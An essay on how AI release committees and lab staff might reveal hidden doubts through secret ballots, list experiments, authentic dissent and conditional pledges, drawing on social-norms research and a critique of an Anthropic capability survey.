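In her commentary on the article, Kanter describes a safer method for companies where people aren't ready to talk openly. A colleague of hers set up unattended computer terminals at a large, bureaucratic company so employees could write anonymous comments and reply to each other's. Kanter calls this "organizational graffiti". It can reveal that somebody has a doubt, but not how many people share it, because ten complaints may come from one person.

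### A ballot with two questions

Suppose the seven members of a release committee each answer two questions in secret before they meet. Would you release this version now, with the planned safeguards? How many of the other six do you think would?

If k of the seven members would release the model and everyone correctly guesses how many of the other six would, the average guess is 6k/7, because each supporter has k − 1 supporters among the other six and each opponent has k.

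Suppose two members would release, but the average guess is 5. Correct guesses would have averaged about 1.7. The opponents must be overestimating support too, because even if both supporters guessed 6, the five opponents' guesses would have to average 4.6, when the right answer for each of them is 2. Most of the opponents therefore don't know they are in the majority. If this committee recommended release, it would be announcing a false consensus.

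Now suppose six would release and the average guess is 6. Since 6 is the highest possible guess, everyone must have guessed it. The six supporters have each overlooked the one opponent, who correctly believes she is alone. The committee really does agree, but it may still be wrong. Its members may have followed the first two people to express an opinion, or all explained away the same warning. The lone opponent may also be the only person who read the worrying test result closely. To check for this, the committee could use the ballot to ask each member what evidence they had seen for themselves.

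| Would release now | Average guess | Average if all guessed correctly | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1.7 | False consensus in favour of release |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | Members know that most of them are opposed, so if they recommend release anyway, fear or deference is more likely |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | A split that the members understand |
| 6 | 6 | 5.1 | Real agreement, which may be mistaken |
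| 6 | 2 | 5.1 | False consensus in favour of waiting |

The first and second rows have the same number of supporters, so a ballot with only the first question could not tell them apart.

### What Saudi men did when they learned their neighbours' views

The best evidence that people act differently once they learn such a result comes from Riyadh. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment held there in October 2017 with 500 married men aged 18 to 35. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. Each answered almost the same two questions: whether he thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, and how many of the others he thought would agree. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63 per cent, but 87 per cent agreed.

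The researchers then showed half the men, chosen at random, the true figure for their own group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32 per cent signed their wives up, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Among men who had underestimated their neighbours' support, the information raised the rate from 21 to 34 per cent. It made no significant difference to the rest, though the experiment was too small to show that the two kinds of men responded differently.

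Three to five months later the researchers telephoned the men again. Wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (16 per cent against 6) and to have interviewed for one (6 per cent against 1). Slightly more of them had such a job (9 per cent against 7), but that difference could easily be due to chance. These figures rely on what husbands reported, and about a quarter of the original men were not in the follow-up.

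In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. It told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Among the women who were not told this, 18 per cent chose the malls, and the information raised that share by 15 percentage points.

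So correcting people's beliefs about others can change what they do as well as what they tell a researcher. But even among the informed men, two in three took the gift card. A man can believe women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to take a job, much as an engineer can worry about AI and still want to release a model.

A committee also differs from the husbands in Riyadh because each husband could act on the news alone, with no superior to overrule him. Five committee members who learn that they are a majority can stop a release only if the committee has the power to decide. If it does, the news may affect them more than it affected the husbands, because they know they will win.

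In another national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues also found that men who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives had nearly accurate beliefs about other men's views, while those who rarely discussed it were badly wrong. Conversation may have corrected the mistake, or men who already knew that others agreed with them may have felt freer to bring it up.

### Getting honest answers

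In the Saudi study, the researchers took great care to keep the men's answers secret. The surveyors had a list of names but couldn't see the answers, which reached the researchers with only the last three digits of each man's phone number. Every other chair faced backwards so that nobody could read his neighbour's screen.

A committee of seven can't offer its members that much protection. If the ballot is unanimous, everyone knows how everyone voted. If two people vote no in March and only one does in April, when a member is on holiday, the chair will probably guess that the absent member was one of the two. An outsider could count the votes and report only whether at least three people were opposed, which would protect a lone opponent but also hide her warning.

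Individual answers are easier to keep secret in a workforce of thousands, where a company could use a list experiment. Half the staff, chosen at random, read four ordinary statements and report how many they agree with, but not which. The other half read the same four plus "I would delay this release". If the first half averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40 per cent of the staff would delay the release, though no individual has said so. Bursztyn and colleagues used this method in their national survey to check whether men had answered honestly. It showed 80 per cent support for women working, close to the 82 per cent who had expressed support directly. The method wouldn't work for a committee of seven, because each half would have only three or four members, and one member who happened to agree with one more of the ordinary statements would move the average by at least 0.25.

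Members should vote by secret ballot after the test results arrive but before they discuss them, and before the company promises customers a release date. A second secret ballot after the discussion would help show whether members were persuaded or only felt pressure to agree. If secret support rises from two of seven members to six, the discussion changed people's minds, for good or bad reasons. If it stays at two but all seven raise their hands for release, the other five are only complying. Kanter also recommends checkpoints during a project, because people sometimes don't know what they think until it is under way. A training run that lasts months would allow several.

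Small changes in wording can produce different answers. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked students at King Saud University the two Saudi questions about women's work and four other questions. The students mostly underestimated support in the same way, but the pattern differed markedly on three questions about how women's work affects the family. A committee might likewise misjudge its members' views on releasing a model this week but judge their general worries about it quite well.

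People may misreport even a carefully worded statement. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that they had urged the government to slow development itself. An executive who hears a summary of a ballot could make the same mistake, so the result should include the exact question.

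People also answer differently depending on who will read the result. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels then ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Staff might also be guarded in a ballot that the legal team counted. But if only the committee's chair sees the result, the members will go on misjudging one another's views. The whole committee needs to see the totals, and nobody with power over its members' careers should see the individual answers.

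### Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees

No AI developer seems to have disclosed a private vote among its staff or advisers on whether to release a model. The nearest thing is a survey Anthropic uses to judge what its models can do. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* listed an "internal model evaluation and use survey" in 2025. In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company relied mainly on this survey to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, because most of its automated tests had become too easy for the model.

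The evaluator METR, which had access to the questions, examined that argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It objected that the form's wording suggested the answer Anthropic expected. The heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 2 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent.

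Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

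METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and it agreed that the risk was very low, though largely because of other evidence. But the follow-up could move the result in only one direction. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, and the company didn't check. Employees may also prefer to give a reassuring answer if they expect the company to contact them after an alarming one.

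METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either a "very unlikely" option or a free choice of percentage. These changes would improve the survey of capabilities, but it still wouldn't show whether the 16 employees wanted to release the model or what each thought the other 15 wanted. Anthropic could find out by adding the two questions from the ballot.

### Appointed critics and real ones

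Kanter also recommends appointing devil's advocates to argue against whatever the group favours. She thinks the role makes criticism less risky because everyone knows it isn't personal. She also thinks members should take turns at it until questioning becomes a habit.

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth had long doubted that appointing a devil's advocate works. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes testing it with students at Berkeley. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. They all favoured a low sum. The messages each participant read from the others were scripted. In some groups, one scripted member argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using the same arguments in both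 cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position, which is roughly the opposite of what people who use the technique hope for.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried three versions of the devil's advocate. In the first, nobody knew the advocate's real opinion. In the second, everyone knew that she privately agreed with the majority, and in the third, everyone knew that she believed what she was arguing. After eight rounds on a management problem, participants proposed solutions. Only those who had faced an authentic dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones. Even the advocate who believed her own argument, and typed the same words as the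 authentic dissenter, made no significant difference, because the experimenter had asked her to argue.

Nemeth suggests that people listen differently to someone playing a role because they can't hope to change her mind. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop people from looking only for information that supported the group's favourite option.

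But all these experiments began with a majority that sincerely held its view. Janis described that problem, and real dissent seems to treat it better than an appointed critic does. In an Abilene paradox, most members already have doubts and need an excuse to mention them. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one challenger frees other people even if the challenger is wrong. An appointed critic might do the same for people who secretly agree with the criticism, but these experiments didn't test that.

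If an appointed critic really does oppose the release, her colleagues may also think she is only playing the role. She is safer than if she spoke for herself, but they learn less about her own view. An appointed critic can still be useful for finding faults in a plan, as long as nobody counts her objections as a vote.

### Pledges that depend on other people

In a conditional pledge, people promise to act only if enough others promise the same. Suppose each member of the committee of seven can give an outsider a sealed note promising to vote against release if at least three others do too. A doubter then doesn't have to guess her colleagues' views correctly. She can sign even if she thinks she is alone, because if too few others sign, the outsider will destroy the notes and her colleagues won't know she signed.

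With the stakes used earlier for this committee, a doubter needed a 29 per cent chance of success to make speaking up worthwhile. Even if a failed pledge had a one in ten chance of leaking, she would need only about a 4 per cent chance of success to make signing worthwhile.

In May 2026, a proposal called *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applied this idea to whole companies. Researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for some number of months if enough employees at every leading developer made the same promise. They could take leave, or come to work and do only safety research. The companies listed were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The number of signatures and the length of the stoppage would be set after a survey of what researchers would accept.

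A website would collect signatories' real names and keep them confidential unless every company reached the required number. Until then, it would publish only a running total for each company, under labels such as "Org. A". Those totals might correct some mistaken beliefs even if the stoppage never happened. But a researcher who couldn't tell which total was her employer's would learn less about her colleagues.

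The proposal acknowledges that the website would have to verify that people worked where they said they did without alerting their employers, and its author knew of no way to authenticate a work email address at zero risk. It also acknowledges that signatories could lose their jobs. In the United States, some foreign researchers would then have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor their visas, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. Unlike the member of the committee of seven, who loses nothing if her pledge succeeds, these researchers would lose the most if theirs did. Some who want a slowdown would therefore refuse to sign even if they knew that all their colleagues wanted one too.

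Requiring enough signatures at every company protects each company from having to stop alone, but it also lets any one of them block the plan. If each of the seven independently had an 80 per cent chance of reaching the required number, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only about 21 per cent. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise this to about 33 per cent, but American researchers might then worry about losing ground to China.

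One reader also questioned whether a walkout would slow progress much if capabilities depend more on computing power than on researchers. The proposal's author thought companies still needed their researchers but agreed that researchers might not be able to have a major effect for much longer. The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who would.

If someone did run the website and few people signed, the author thought this could at least strengthen the case for government action by showing that researchers were reluctant to act. It would be ambiguous evidence of what they wanted, though, because researchers might not sign if they distrusted the website or if they were happy with the pace.

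### When the objections are already known

These methods help when people don't know what their colleagues think. By September 2026, many worried employees did know, at least about one another. After Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." In The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a dozen employees of several companies described such conversations, and six people said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

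Group chats are a poor guide to what a whole company thinks, because people tend to join chats with those who agree with them. The people in the chat could still have learned from a secret ballot whether the rest of the staff agreed with them. But Harvey's speech would no longer have helped workers who were already asking executives for a pause.

A ballot would not have removed the executives' reasons for continuing, such as competition from China. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed to slow down together. Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. If a ballot had shown that 60 per cent of employees agreed with him, rather than 30, he still would not have known what the rivals would do.

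At Google in 2023, another survey of the staff who had tried Bard would have added little to a note that nearly 7,000 people had seen. A ballot of the senior leaders who approved the launch might have revealed something new, unless they were all following Pichai.

If a chief executive releases a model after seeing that five of seven advisers oppose it, he has overruled them, and a better way of asking their views would not have stopped him. The ballot would still leave a dated record of what the advisers thought before anyone knew how the release would turn out. At OpenAI, the board can reverse the chief executive's decision, so that record could change the outcome if the directors saw it before the launch.
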